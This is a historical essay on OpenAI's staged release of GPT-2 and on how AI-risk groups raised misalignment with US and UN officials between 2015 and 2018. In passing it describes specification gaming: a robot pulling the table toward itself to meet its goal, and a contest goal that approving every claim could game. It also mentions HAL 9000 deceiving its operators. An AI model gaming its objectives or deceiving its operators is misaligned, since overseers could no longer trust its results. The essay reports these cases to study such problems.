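OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages to predict the next word in a text. By predicting one word after another, it could continue any opening a user gave it. When OpenAI gave it the start of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 wrote the rest, including an evolutionary biologist named Dr. Jorge Pérez. It also made mistakes, such as describing fires that burned under water. OpenAI admitted in its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), that getting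 a good passage usually took a few tries.

### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Larger versions wrote more coherently. OpenAI released the smallest when it announced GPT-2 in February, and Synced (2019) reported the release of the largest on 5 November.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
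| 14 February | 124 million | Code for generating text, and a technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release, and a template contract for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector, and an updated report |

In February OpenAI withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use them to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". Its examples were all misuse: misleading news, impersonation, fake or abusive posts on social media, and spam. Biased language can also cause unintended harm, but the announcement did not discuss misalignment.

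In February 2019, OpenAI promised only to discuss its release strategy again in six months. It began using the term "staged release" in May, and MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of OpenAI's stance. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's main report on the episode, is written as if OpenAI had chosen staging from the start, which makes the February plan look more settled than it was.

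OpenAI released the second model in May, reasoning that it was riskier than the first but much less risky than the largest, and that many others could already train something similar. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues also cited the lack of visible misuse and the useful applications people had built, such as code completion tools.

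In November OpenAI argued that the largest model was only slightly more convincing than the one already public, and that releasing it would help researchers trying to detect its output. Other groups had published larger models since August. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule anyway, to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

### What OpenAI looked for and found

Solaiman and colleagues sorted potential abusers by skill, from internet trolls to programmers who could build a spam tool to states and other well-funded groups. OpenAI watched public forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organizing hate campaigns. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but few explicit plans and no sign of anyone writing the code. These people seemed to know little about machine learning, and by mid-May they were discussing misuse less. Solaiman and colleagues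 thought press coverage of the launch had prompted the discussion, so OpenAI's warning probably gave some of these people the idea of misusing GPT-2.

This was reasonable evidence about trolls and amateur spammers, but it was weak evidence about states, which do not plan on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, and they also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. For most of the nine months, the public had only the weaker versions, so the lack of misuse could not show that the strongest version would be harmless.

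OpenAI also arranged for outsiders to test how believable GPT-2's text was. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain first used samples that a person had selected. OpenAI reported that 72% of readers in one group found these credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. Their second experiment used unselected stories, 300 from each of the three larger models, all generated from the first sentence of an article about a seized North Korean cargo ship. For each model, 200 people each rated one story.

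The average credibility scores, out of 10, were 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, from the smallest model to the largest. The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant. Readers often noticed errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible, though one complained that a story mentioned two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some readers suspected fake news, but none said they thought a machine had written the story.

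The largest GPT-2 model was only slightly more persuasive than the 774-million-parameter version released in August, and OpenAI took this as a reason to release the largest one too. The small difference could equally have been a reason to regret the August release.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism tested a more specific danger, that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. They fine-tuned, or further trained, versions of the model on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, then had each version complete a sentence about the greatest danger facing the world. The completions quickly took on each ideology's vocabulary, though the white supremacist model's text at one point called for the destruction of Christianity before returning to attacks on Islam. The experiment showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 in this way, but not that any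 had done so.

Text generated by GPT-2 was hard to detect reliably. OpenAI's simple detector, which used the frequency of words and word pairs, correctly identified text 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. The detector OpenAI released in November was about 95% accurate. In August, the company had said that a working system would probably need accuracy of 99.9% or more.

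Suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them written by a machine, and its detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It catches 9,500 of the machine's posts but also flags 49,500 that people wrote. A detector that was right 99.9% of the time would wrongly flag 990. Fine-tuning the model made its text even harder to detect. Solaiman and colleagues therefore expected websites to rely heavily on other clues, such as how fast an account writes and how many accounts share an internet address.

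### The critics

Many AI researchers suspected OpenAI of exaggerating GPT-2's danger to advertise its work. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews, Shevlane explains that the suspicion came easily because a laboratory that calls its model unusually dangerous also implies that it is unusually good. Yet GPT-2 used familiar methods on a larger scale. One researcher joked that it must be dangerous because it had slightly beaten the previous best score on a standard test.

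Clark, Brundage and their colleague Amanda Askell discussed the decision on launch day in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope of keeping up with AI advances*. Clark compared OpenAI to a company that launches a lawn mower by telling reporters it sometimes leaks oil. He thought journalists wanted to write more about AI's flaws, and hoped giving them the story would lead to a better discussion. Askell said OpenAI was being honest about its intentions so that people who disagreed could at least follow its reasoning.

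Clark's answer does not fully rebut the accusation of hype, because he was describing a press strategy, and "too dangerous to release" made a good headline. But OpenAI's worry seems to have been sincere. Staff later told Shevlane that they had been uneasy about the model for months before the launch, and that people had advised them not to release it before the November 2018 US elections.

Others thought OpenAI was sincere but had made the wrong choice. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) appeared the day after the launch and made a case for release, without claiming to settle the question. Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, went further in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, published in The Gradient. He agreed that societies must restrict destructive technologies such as nuclear weapons, but argued that deceptive ones lose most of their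 power once everyone knows about them. Stalin could remove his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered, whereas Photoshop has done little damage because everyone has heard of it.

The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied that media had never been easier to fake, and that people had never relied more on social media for the truth. The Cornell experiments partly support this reply, since readers in 2019 did not suspect that a machine had written the text. But OpenAI's publicity also warned the public, so Zhang and OpenAI disagreed less about raising awareness than about whether to release the model too. Zhang was even willing to accept a short delay if OpenAI committed to a release date.

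Zhang also thought the evidence of danger was weak. OpenAI had picked its best samples, and even the unicorn story gave the animals one horn in one sentence and four in the next. He did not think anyone could directly misuse what he had seen. But he had judged GPT-2's typical output from the wrong page of samples. After an OpenAI researcher pointed this out, he added a correction saying that the unselected text was much closer to the showcase examples than he had first thought.

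His objection about research has held up better. Most scientists could not run the full GPT-2 to check or extend OpenAI's work. OpenAI gave access to four partner institutions, but its standard contract required them to submit papers for review 30 days before publication and let OpenAI block any paper on safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access, partly so that auditors would not fear losing access after an unflattering result.

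Withholding GPT-2 was also of limited use if others could build it. Shevlane put the computing cost at roughly $25,000 to $50,000. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his own version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Two students at Brown University published their own version in August, partly to show it was possible. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a similar model designed to write fake news. At first they shared its largest version only with researchers who asked.

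Shevlane estimates that OpenAI delayed the public availability of a model like the full GPT-2 by about four to seven months. OpenAI withheld its model for nine months, so withholding it for the last part of that period probably protected nobody. The estimated delay was still much longer than some critics expected, and several groups cooperated voluntarily.

### Practice for more capable models

OpenAI also withheld GPT-2 to start an early discussion about what AI researchers should publish, because it believed they would eventually need rules. This reason applied even if GPT-2 was too weak to do much harm. In its announcement, OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong for this model. Brundage told 80,000 Hours that laboratories had kept models private before. OpenAI's innovation was to say openly that it was doing so because of misuse, in order to establish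 a norm.

Shevlane's later interviews are consistent with this. A senior member of OpenAI recalled wanting to withhold the model because of malicious use, but also as "a symbolic thing". He thought that if laboratories did not begin to change their habits while the idea seemed like a joke, they would not be ready in five years, when it mattered. He also remembered Google researchers describing the generation of long, realistic articles as an exciting application. OpenAI wanted to speak first so that the public would hear about the risks.

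This resembles Aguirre's argument that a treaty on autonomous weapons would be a rehearsal for governing AGI. The evidence about motive is stronger for GPT-2, because OpenAI stated its second purpose on the day of the launch, while Aguirre set out his argument five years after FLI's open letter. OpenAI's experiment was also much easier to begin, because one laboratory could act and hope others would follow, whereas a treaty needed the consent of governments that opposed it.

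Staged release helps against misuse because it keeps a model away from people who might abuse it and gives everyone else time to prepare. It would do little about a misaligned system that caused harm inside the laboratory before its release. Some of the habits could still carry over, such as testing a model before deciding what to do with it and talking to rival developers. Solaiman and colleagues found talking to rivals difficult even for GPT-2, because companies rarely discuss unpublished work, and OpenAI mostly failed to find out how far other groups had got in replicating the model.

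### Release and monitoring after GPT-2

OpenAI kept its next model, GPT-3, on its own computers and from June 2020 let selected customers use it over the internet, an approach the malicious-use report had suggested. This let OpenAI review what customers planned to do and stop those who misused the model. Staged release could not allow this, because once OpenAI had published GPT-2, anyone could run it in private, and OpenAI could only look for signs of abuse on public forums.

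OpenAI reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that it had stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3. Political disinformation, its main worry in 2019, was less prominent than it had expected. It also found spam for dubious medical products and people acting out racist fantasies. OpenAI had limited the length of GPT-3's output to prevent long fake articles, but the limit made little difference. It came to think that short posts promoting misleading content might be the greater risk.

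Staged release remained one option among several, but a model could leak between stages, which had not happened with GPT-2. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI at first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as an online service and intended to publish the model later. Someone leaked the model 12 days after the service opened.

*GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes an essay in which Clark, by then at Anthropic, looked back on the decision. Clark wrote that people who forecast AI risks have a poor record of predicting the timing, extent and severity of harms, and that this is a serious problem for anyone who uses such forecasts to justify policy. He still supported the 2019 announcement's recommendation that governments systematically monitor the spread and effects of AI. Willison noted that by 2024 anyone could train a model like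 GPT-2 for about $20.

In 2026, companies that sold access to private models could still monitor their customers, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3. Anthropic could describe the 2025 hacking campaign in detail because the attackers had used Claude through its service. Developers who publish their models for download cannot monitor users in this way or withdraw a model if people misuse it.

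## When misalignment was put to governments, 2015 to 2018

In June 2018, OpenAI warned two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives about misaligned AI systems that cause harm "in blind pursuit of a poorly-specified goal". Less than eight months later, when it announced GPT-2, it warned the public about fake news and spam. People from AI-risk organizations discussed advanced AI with officials several times between 2015 and 2018. They mostly wanted officials to pay attention to it, and rarely asked for specific action.

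### A side event at the United Nations

Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark spoke at an event at UN headquarters in New York on 7 October 2015, during the General Assembly's annual session. Georgia's delegation had organized the event with the UN's crime and justice research institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom sets out threats from future technologies at UN meeting* (2015). The event's main subject was how countries should prepare for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Tegmark begins almost two hours into the video of the event, and Bostrom follows 20 minutes later.

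Tegmark (2015), in *AI safety at the United Nations*, wrote that he and Bostrom spoke about "how to avoid AI risk", and Gizmodo Australia reported a discussion of the threats from artificial superintelligence. Russell had talked to diplomats in Geneva about weapons six months earlier, but Bostrom and Tegmark talked about superintelligence, which worried their own institutes most.

They do not seem to have asked for much. FHI said the aim was to make delegates more aware of the current and probable future capabilities of AI and autonomous robots. Tegmark's short note calls the visit "quite the adventure" but mentions neither a proposal nor the delegates' reaction. The event shows that the heads of FHI and FLI were willing to discuss superintelligence with diplomats less than three months after FLI's letter on autonomous weapons. It is weak evidence of what the diplomats thought. Given the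 rest of the programme, some may have seen AI as one more dangerous material to keep away from terrorists.

### The White House report

MIRI and OpenAI both answered the White House OSTP's 2016 request for comments on AI. The first reply published in *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) is about running cities.

In October 2016 a committee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report explained the argument about superintelligence, in which an intelligent system might design a better one, which might design a better one still, until machines far surpassed people and people lost control or became extinct. It cited papers by MIRI and FHI, but concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy". Engadget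 quoted that line the same day in *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016).

The committee gave two reasons. It agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. It also thought the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. In its view, officials could best prepare for speculative risks by dealing with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused, while funding some research on longer-term capabilities.

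The second reason resembles the case that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had made four months earlier for discussing accidents without extreme scenarios. It is a good argument about which policies to adopt, because careful testing is useful on either view, but a weaker one about how much to spend. The government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. Officials who saw a serious chance of extinction within a few decades would surely have wanted to spend more of that on control than officials who saw almost none.

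MIRI nevertheless called the result "very promising". But Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin, in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (Hibbard, 2016), objected that the White House had likened AI's promise to advances in mobile computing. He thought the right comparison was the appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the officials knew they were understating AI's impact and did not want to alarm the public. If he was right, they were choosing their words with an audience in mind, as AI-risk organizations were.

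Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016) noted that the White House did not push for broad regulation of AI. The White House (2016) published its next report, on automation and jobs, that December.

Others in and around the US government held a range of views. Barack Obama discussed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a 2016 interview with WIRED. Hillary Clinton later wrote that she came home from each campaign trip to Silicon Valley more alarmed about AI, though her staff dreaded that she would mention it to voters. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the Defense Department, was dismissive, writing in 2017 that most computer scientists found the claimed existential threats "at best uninformed".

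### The Senate asks about the demon

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 November 2016. The office of Sen. Ted Cruz, who chaired the hearing, called it the first in Congress devoted solely to AI.

*Statement of Greg Brockman* introduced OpenAI as a non-profit company with a mission to build "safe, advanced AI" and spread its benefits. Brockman wanted the United States to compete on applications of AI but cooperate on basic research, to measure progress, and to coordinate with industry on safety, security and ethics. He compared AI to the internet, whose builders had added security too late. He cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as a roadmap for research but did not describe any of the problems to the senators. His written statement does not mention superintelligence or the possibility that a system might pursue the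 wrong goal.

According to The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016), the senators themselves asked about long-term risks and brought up Elon Musk's remark that building AI was like "summoning the demon". Musk was then one of OpenAI's two chairmen. Brockman replied that general AI could be "ten to a hundred years away" and that it was more important to work on questions people could already answer, which would help with later ones such as job losses. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft said there was a lot of hype about general AI. Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, compared existing systems to "idiot savants". Brockman thought the biggest risk was that the field would lose its openness.

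This was probably the best opportunity anyone had to explain misalignment to senators, because they had asked. Brockman may have believed what he said. Ten years is also much sooner than the "at least decades" in the White House report, and could have alarmed a senator. But Brockman, representing OpenAI, had directed the discussion towards nearer problems, much as the White House had. The senators may have been more interested in other things anyway. The Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* (2016) described them as particularly keen to remove barriers to innovation.

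### Musk and the governors

Musk made the most dramatic of these appeals on 15 July 2017, at a National Governors Association meeting in Rhode Island. Brian Sandoval, the governor of Nevada, asked with a grin whether robots would take everyone's jobs, according to WNCW's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* (2017). Musk said that robots would do everything better than people, and that he was worried about more than jobs. *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'* (Morris, 2017) reported that Musk was unusually subdued and told the governors he had access to the most advanced AI.

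He also said that AI was a rare case in which governments should be "proactive in regulation instead of reactive", because by the time they reacted it would be too late (SiliconANGLE (2017) has the fullest quotation). OpenAI did not ask Congress for proactive regulation.

State governors were an odd audience for this, since none of them could do much about AI research in other states, let alone other countries. Musk was also an awkward advocate for regulation that day. AppleMagazine's *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors* (2017) pointed out that he had begun by asking some of the governors to lift the state laws that stopped his company from selling cars directly to customers.

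Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, criticized Musk's speech, according to Fortune (2017). The episode is not a good test of how governments respond to arguments about misalignment. Musk was a celebrity answering a question about jobs, and a governor could not tell from the phrase "existential risk" whether to fear the machine or the person using it.

### OpenAI returns to Congress

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, testified to a House subcommittee on 18 April 2018. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark 2018) concentrates on ethical norms, the workforce and the measurement of AI progress, and covers misuse at much greater length than safety. Clark warned of fake videos of politicians and summarized *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, including its scenario of a cleaning robot that carries a bomb. On safety, he wrote two sentences about systems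 that make "alien" mistakes and might cause accidents, and a later sentence about helping developers everywhere build systems that follow their operators' intentions. He also attached OpenAI's Charter, in which the company promised research on making AGI safe and warned that the late stages of AGI development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions".

In *Game Changers* (2018), a House Oversight Committee transcript, members Robin Kelly and Gerald Connolly both quoted the malicious-use report's prediction about cyberattacks, two months after the report came out. Members also asked about privacy, biased algorithms, jobs and export controls. Ben Buchanan, a researcher at Harvard, said in his opening remarks that although "AI safety" made people think of the Terminator, the real risk was subtler and "still quite severe", but no member asked him what that risk was.

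Darrell Issa, a Republican from California, also came close to the subject. He played a recording of HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as the surviving astronaut shuts it down. Issa said HAL could hold a conversation but did not have to answer honestly, and he asked whether developers would make algorithms that people could question and diagnose. Alignment researchers worry, among other things, about machines that deceive their operators. But Issa immediately asked the head of a trade association about privacy standards, so none of the witnesses took up the point.

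Clark explained misalignment clearly when asked about using algorithms to predict crime. OpenAI had trained a robot to reach for a water bottle. The robot learned to pull the table towards itself, which met the objective "but not really in the way we wanted it to". Clark concluded that courts and police should be cautious about algorithms whose reasoning nobody can inspect.

Clark had made a similar point earlier, when the chairman, Will Hurd, asked how to judge a competition to reduce overpayments by Medicare, the public health insurance program. Clark warned that a system will work mindlessly towards whatever goal people give it. He then suggested scoring entries by how quickly people got through the system, and said he couldn't think of anything too bad that would happen. But an entry could score well by approving every claim immediately, which would make the overpayments worse. Clark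 also advised the committee to analyse the goal before setting it, and his own suggestion shows why that is needed. People could understand both of his examples without believing in superintelligence.

The hearing in June went further because the committee had chosen AGI as its subject. According to the hearing's charter, in the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), its purpose was to understand how narrow and general AI differ and to explore what general AI might mean for society. Brockman wrote in *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman* that OpenAI focused on AGI because other people neglected it and it might arrive sooner than they expected. The computing power behind the largest AI training runs had grown 300,000-fold in six years. He did not know whether more computing power would be enough to produce AGI, and thought it unwise to be confident either way.

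Brockman saw rapid change as the core danger, because it could leave society somewhere it did not want to be before anyone noticed. He also asked how developers could make AGI act on its operators' values, and compared a system with a badly specified goal to Bear Stearns, the investment bank that collapsed in 2008. He said some people thought this problem would be easy and others thought it unimaginably difficult, but "no one knows for sure". He also said a military race could push a country into using an AGI before checking that it was safe. Congress had a plain account of misalignment, and of the structural risk that could make it worse, eight months before Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article was published.

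Members gave their opening statements before Brockman spoke, so the statements reflect what they already thought. Barbara Comstock, who chaired the hearing, said that AGI was decades away. She then quoted Musk's warning about civilization and asked whether people might one day lose control of their machines. She called the idea "farfetched" but acknowledged that scientists were discussing it. She said her constituents were more concerned in the short term about cybersecurity, privacy and jobs. Daniel Lipinski, the senior Democrat on her subcommittee, strongly feared that AI could be "the stuff of nightmares" as well as dreams. He spent much of his statement on jobs, but he expected Congress to eventually face the questions raised in science fiction and wanted it to be ready.

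The table sets out the risks and requests in OpenAI's three written statements.

| Statement | Main risks | Requests to government |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman, November 2016 | The US loses its lead; hype misleads policymakers; developers think about security too late | More money for basic research; more AI academics; a wider mix of professions in AI; competitions; monitoring of the field; meetings with industry |
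| Clark, April 2018 | Fake media and propaganda; hacking; surveillance; robots as weapons; bias; job losses; unreliable systems; a race to AGI (in the attached Charter) | More dialogue with researchers; a workshop on malicious use; doctoral fellowships; help for university start-ups; retraining; competitions; long-term measurement of AI; perhaps a revived Office of Technology Assessment; studies of AI's economic effects |
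| Brockman, June 2018 | Change too fast to manage; AGI that does not follow its operators' values; a military race; unequal benefits; abuse by "rogue actors" | Measurement of AI progress; foundations for international coordination |

Misalignment was absent from the first list of risks, marginal in the second and prominent in the third, but the requests changed much less. Only one of the 17 referred directly to the safety of AI systems: Clark's suggestion of "safety and predictability" as one of several subjects for competitions. None was for money for alignment research. Measurement might have given governments some warning of AGI, and Brockman hoped that officials who measured AI in different countries would start talking to each other. But when he spoke about badly specified goals in June, he proposed nothing that Congress could fund or require to deal with them.

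### How officials might have responded to more pressure

The organizations asked for so little that officials had almost no chance to refuse. Officials in these years did listen to concerns about machines escaping control, though some smiled. A UN institute helped organize an event that covered the subject, the White House summarized the argument accurately, senators asked about it, and a House committee held a hearing on AGI.

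Governments usually answered that AGI was decades away. The White House relied on private-sector experts for this view, and JASON cited the opinion of most computer scientists. If FHI or MIRI had pressed officials harder, the officials would probably have checked with other AI researchers, most of whom in 2016 would have reassured them. So the organizations might have had to persuade more of the field first, or argue that the work needed to start decades before AGI arrived.

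Much would also have depended on what they asked for. The White House had already recommended research on longer-term capabilities, so a modest proposal to fund alignment work would have fitted its policy. Limits on AGI development would have been far harder to win from a White House that did not want broad regulation, or from senators who wanted fewer barriers to innovation. Musk's call for early regulation came closest to testing this, but his fame and the setting make the result hard to interpret.

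Six episodes in under three years are very few. Five were American, and OpenAI supplied the witness for three. Nobody took the same request to the same officials year after year, as the campaign against autonomous weapons did in Geneva. The Obama administration left office three months after publishing its report, so the officials who had studied the argument most closely were no longer in government to be persuaded. The committees that invited OpenAI to testify were presumably more curious about AI than most, so these episodes may make Congress look more receptive than it was.

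The quotations from the malicious-use report in April 2018 suggest that a better test would have included a similar document on misalignment. The report was recent and widely publicized, had 26 authors, and contained a sentence about cyberattacks that Kelly and Connolly could read aloud. All they had on misalignment that afternoon was Clark's story about the robot and the table, which he told near the end.

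## Was the emphasis deliberate?

AI-risk organizations wrote a report on malicious use that members of Congress could quote, but no equivalent report on misalignment. This difference may have been a strategy, or it may have resulted from many separate decisions about what to work on. The table compares three cases in which AI-risk organizations raised weapons or misuse first with two in which they told officials about advanced AI.

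| Case | Who started it | Audience | Request | Partners | Stated link to AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2015–2018 | Human rights groups; FLI joined later | Diplomats, AI researchers, the public | A ban; later, a pledge not to help build the weapons | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots; AI professors | None in the July 2015 letter; Aguirre explained one in 2020 |
| Malicious-use report, 2018 | FHI and CSER | Policymakers, AI researchers | More cooperation, more study, more attention to dual use | OpenAI; digital rights and security groups; academics | One paragraph on people giving powerful AI a dangerous goal |
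| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI | AI researchers, journalists, the public | New publication habits; government monitoring of AI | Four research institutions | Indirect: practice for more capable models |
| UN side event, 2015 | Georgia's delegation and a UN institute | Diplomats | None known | FHI and FLI supplied speakers | Direct |
| House hearing on AGI, June 2018 | Two House subcommittees | Members of Congress | Measurement of AI progress; foundations for international coordination | OpenAI supplied a witness | Direct |

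The weapons campaign, the malicious-use report and the GPT-2 release all concerned people who might use AI to do harm. All three relied on partners who did not need an opinion about AGI. But their requests had little in common, ranging from a treaty to a change in how laboratories publish.

The cases also differ in who picked the subject. FHI and CSER themselves named their workshop after "bad actors", and OpenAI decided how to announce GPT-2. But OpenAI gave its fullest account of misalignment at a hearing where the House had chosen AGI as the topic. These organizations tended to focus on misuse when they could choose the subject, and mostly discussed AGI when officials invited it. MIRI was an exception, leading with advanced AI when the White House asked for comments in 2016.

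Six explanations for this emphasis are plausible, and several could be true at once. Statements made at the time are usually better evidence than later ones. *What just happened?*, an essay by a former OpenAI employee, argues that people who justify their work by its consequences can easily find reasons for whatever suits them, because the future could go in many ways. The essay is about technical research, but the same problem affects anyone explaining an old policy decision.

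### Dangers that mattered in their own right

AI-risk organizations may have worked on misuse and weapons because they thought these were grave dangers, whatever happened with AGI. *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (Dafoe, 2018) listed four sources of catastrophe from advanced AI. One was superhuman AI "not fully aligned with human values", which could lead to human extinction. The others were a totalitarian government that used AI to make itself very hard to remove, a nuclear war between great powers, and a long competition in which countries or firms kept sacrificing what they valued to keep up. Dafoe thought autonomous weapons might help a dictator stay in power, so someone who accepted this list could oppose them for that reason alone.

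He took a similar approach with security scholars. *Governing the AI Revolution* (2018), the abstract of his talk at CISAC, a Stanford centre for international security, begins with "extreme governance challenges" from AI that already existed or soon would, such as mass unemployment and strategic instability, before turning to superhuman AI.

*AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (Dafoe, 2020) explained the reasoning at more length. People worried about extinction usually pictured a single system far more intelligent than any person. Dafoe wanted them also to picture AI as a general-purpose technology, like steam power or electricity, that could change wars and economies without any system escaping control. For example, "relatively mundane" improvements in sensors, cyberweapons and autonomous weapons might make nuclear war more likely. He compared addressing such indirect causes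 to preventing cancer deaths by reducing smoking, which may do more good than paying for chemotherapy.

This explanation fits Miles Brundage less well, although he led the work on the malicious-use report. In his 2017 career guide, *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, which the website 80,000 Hours has since edited, he wrote that most decisions about near-term AI were unlikely to have very long-lasting effects "in and of themselves". His examples were driverless cars, small-scale job losses, biased algorithms and automated surveillance, so he may not have been thinking of hacking or weapons. While writing the malicious-use report, he told 80,000 Hours in the interview *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists and policy experts* that he tried to focus on issues "that span different time horizons", and gave AI and security as an example. He probably chose misuse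 partly because he expected it to matter both soon and much later.

The explanation also fits poorly with the moderate attacks that the malicious-use report predicted, and with OpenAI's worries about fake news and spam. These are real harms, but they are not the existential risks that some of these organizations were founded to study. The explanation fits best with Russell's warnings about mass killing by small drones, and with Dafoe's work on war and totalitarianism.

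### Experience, contacts and precedents

Brundage's guide gave another reason for near-term work, calling it "a necessary or useful step" for many people, who could use it to build skills and credibility for "more pressing questions". He estimated that less than 10% of AI policy work dealt with highly capable future systems, and thought that work on those systems would probably do more good. He also suggested that people in near-term jobs could bring together those worried about current AI and those worried about later systems.

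This is the clearest statement from the time that near-term policy work could serve long-term aims. However, it was career advice for individuals and does not show that FHI chose its subjects in the same way.

By February 2019 Brundage had moved to OpenAI and thought the distinction between short-term and long-term issues was "super overblown". He told 80,000 Hours on the day of the GPT-2 announcement that he was partly to blame, because his guide had helped to spread the distinction. He thought both kinds of issue would plausibly involve the same laboratories and governments, and perhaps the same measures, such as building connections between laboratories and managing computing power. He also saw growing evidence that AI would improve gradually, without a sudden jump from unimportant to enormously important. If he was right, work on misuse also helped with long-term issues, because a norm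 about publishing GPT-2 was an early version of a norm about publishing its successors.

Jack Clark valued getting to know policymakers. He said in the same interview that he spent perhaps half his time explaining AI to policymakers and others. Many policymakers planned four or five years ahead but rarely heard a coherent technical account of what would happen in that time. He urged listeners to write newsletters for political staff, partly to "make friends with the very people you may want to work with".

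Dafoe developed this into a theory in his 2020 essay. He estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research came from something other than the written results. Research also trained people, drew in experts from other fields, and gave "intellectual authority and prestige" to people who thought carefully about long-term risks. Those people could then advise a president or a chief executive when an important decision came up.

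Dafoe's historical example was the atomic bomb. H.G. Wells imagined such bombs in 1913, and his account helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee that the world would need to control them. But the attempt at international control in 1945 and 1946 depended on Soviet and American bargaining, espionage, technical details, and the personalities of the people involved. Nobody could have planned for all of that in 1913. Dafoe predicted that any plan for the international control of AI written many years in advance was "almost guaranteed to fail", though its writers would learn a lot. He therefore wanted experts who could adapt quickly and whom leaders already trusted.

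Dafoe's theory would make misuse a sensible choice of subject, since a senator is more likely to invite someone back after useful advice on fake videos than after a paper on superintelligence. But applying his theory to misuse in this way is an inference. His argument applies equally to research on AGI, and he published it after all the cases in the table. Aguirre did call autonomous weapons a rehearsal for AGI, but he was also writing in 2020.

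If the organizations raised misuse to gain an audience for AGI, they should later have returned to the same officials to discuss AGI. OpenAI came closest to doing this. In April 2018, Clark testified to a House subcommittee, mainly about misuse and other near-term problems, and two months later Brockman testified to two other subcommittees about AGI. But those two belonged to a different committee, which had chosen the topic itself, so Clark's testimony may have had nothing to do with Brockman's invitation.

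### Something to ask for

FLI could ask governments for a treaty on autonomous weapons, but it is harder to say what it could have asked them to do about misalignment. Brundage's guide recommended research over advocacy because of the "limited set of good proposals currently available to promote". He meant AI policy in general, but his questions about advanced AI were especially far from becoming policies. For example, he asked whether governments and developers could agree in advance on what would make a system too risky to deploy, and which agreements would be enforceable.

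Dafoe's agenda was similarly meant to help scholars find answers. He asked readers to imagine that a leading laboratory realizes it could achieve superhuman abilities in areas such as hacking, persuasion or AI research within 6 to 24 months if it makes a big push. He then asked what advice researchers could give to laboratories, governments and the public. He warned scholars not to expect strong advice from the agenda about which questions to prioritize.

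People considering joining the field noticed the problem too. A reader of Carrick Flynn's *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* discussed his idea of "disentanglement research", which would turn "entangled and under-defined questions" into ones people could study. *Long term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, an undated career profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, advised newcomers to spend their first few years learning "rather than pushing for a specific proposal" and warned that they could easily make things worse by accident.

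The lack of concrete requests to make is a good explanation of why nobody campaigned on misalignment, but a weaker one of why organizations chose misuse. The malicious-use report made hardly any concrete requests either, and OpenAI did not need a government's help to withhold GPT-2. Organizations also had at least one obvious request to make about misalignment, which was money for alignment research.

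Misuse had the advantage of concrete victims and culprits. An official can picture a fake video of a politician even if nobody has told him what to do about it. That may have mattered more than what officials were asked to do, but this is inferred from the scenarios in the malicious-use report and the passages that members of Congress quoted.

### Ridicule

AI-risk researchers had good reason to expect mockery, because the Pentagon's scientific advisers had dismissed talk of existential threats from AI and the phrase "AI safety" reminded people of the Terminator.

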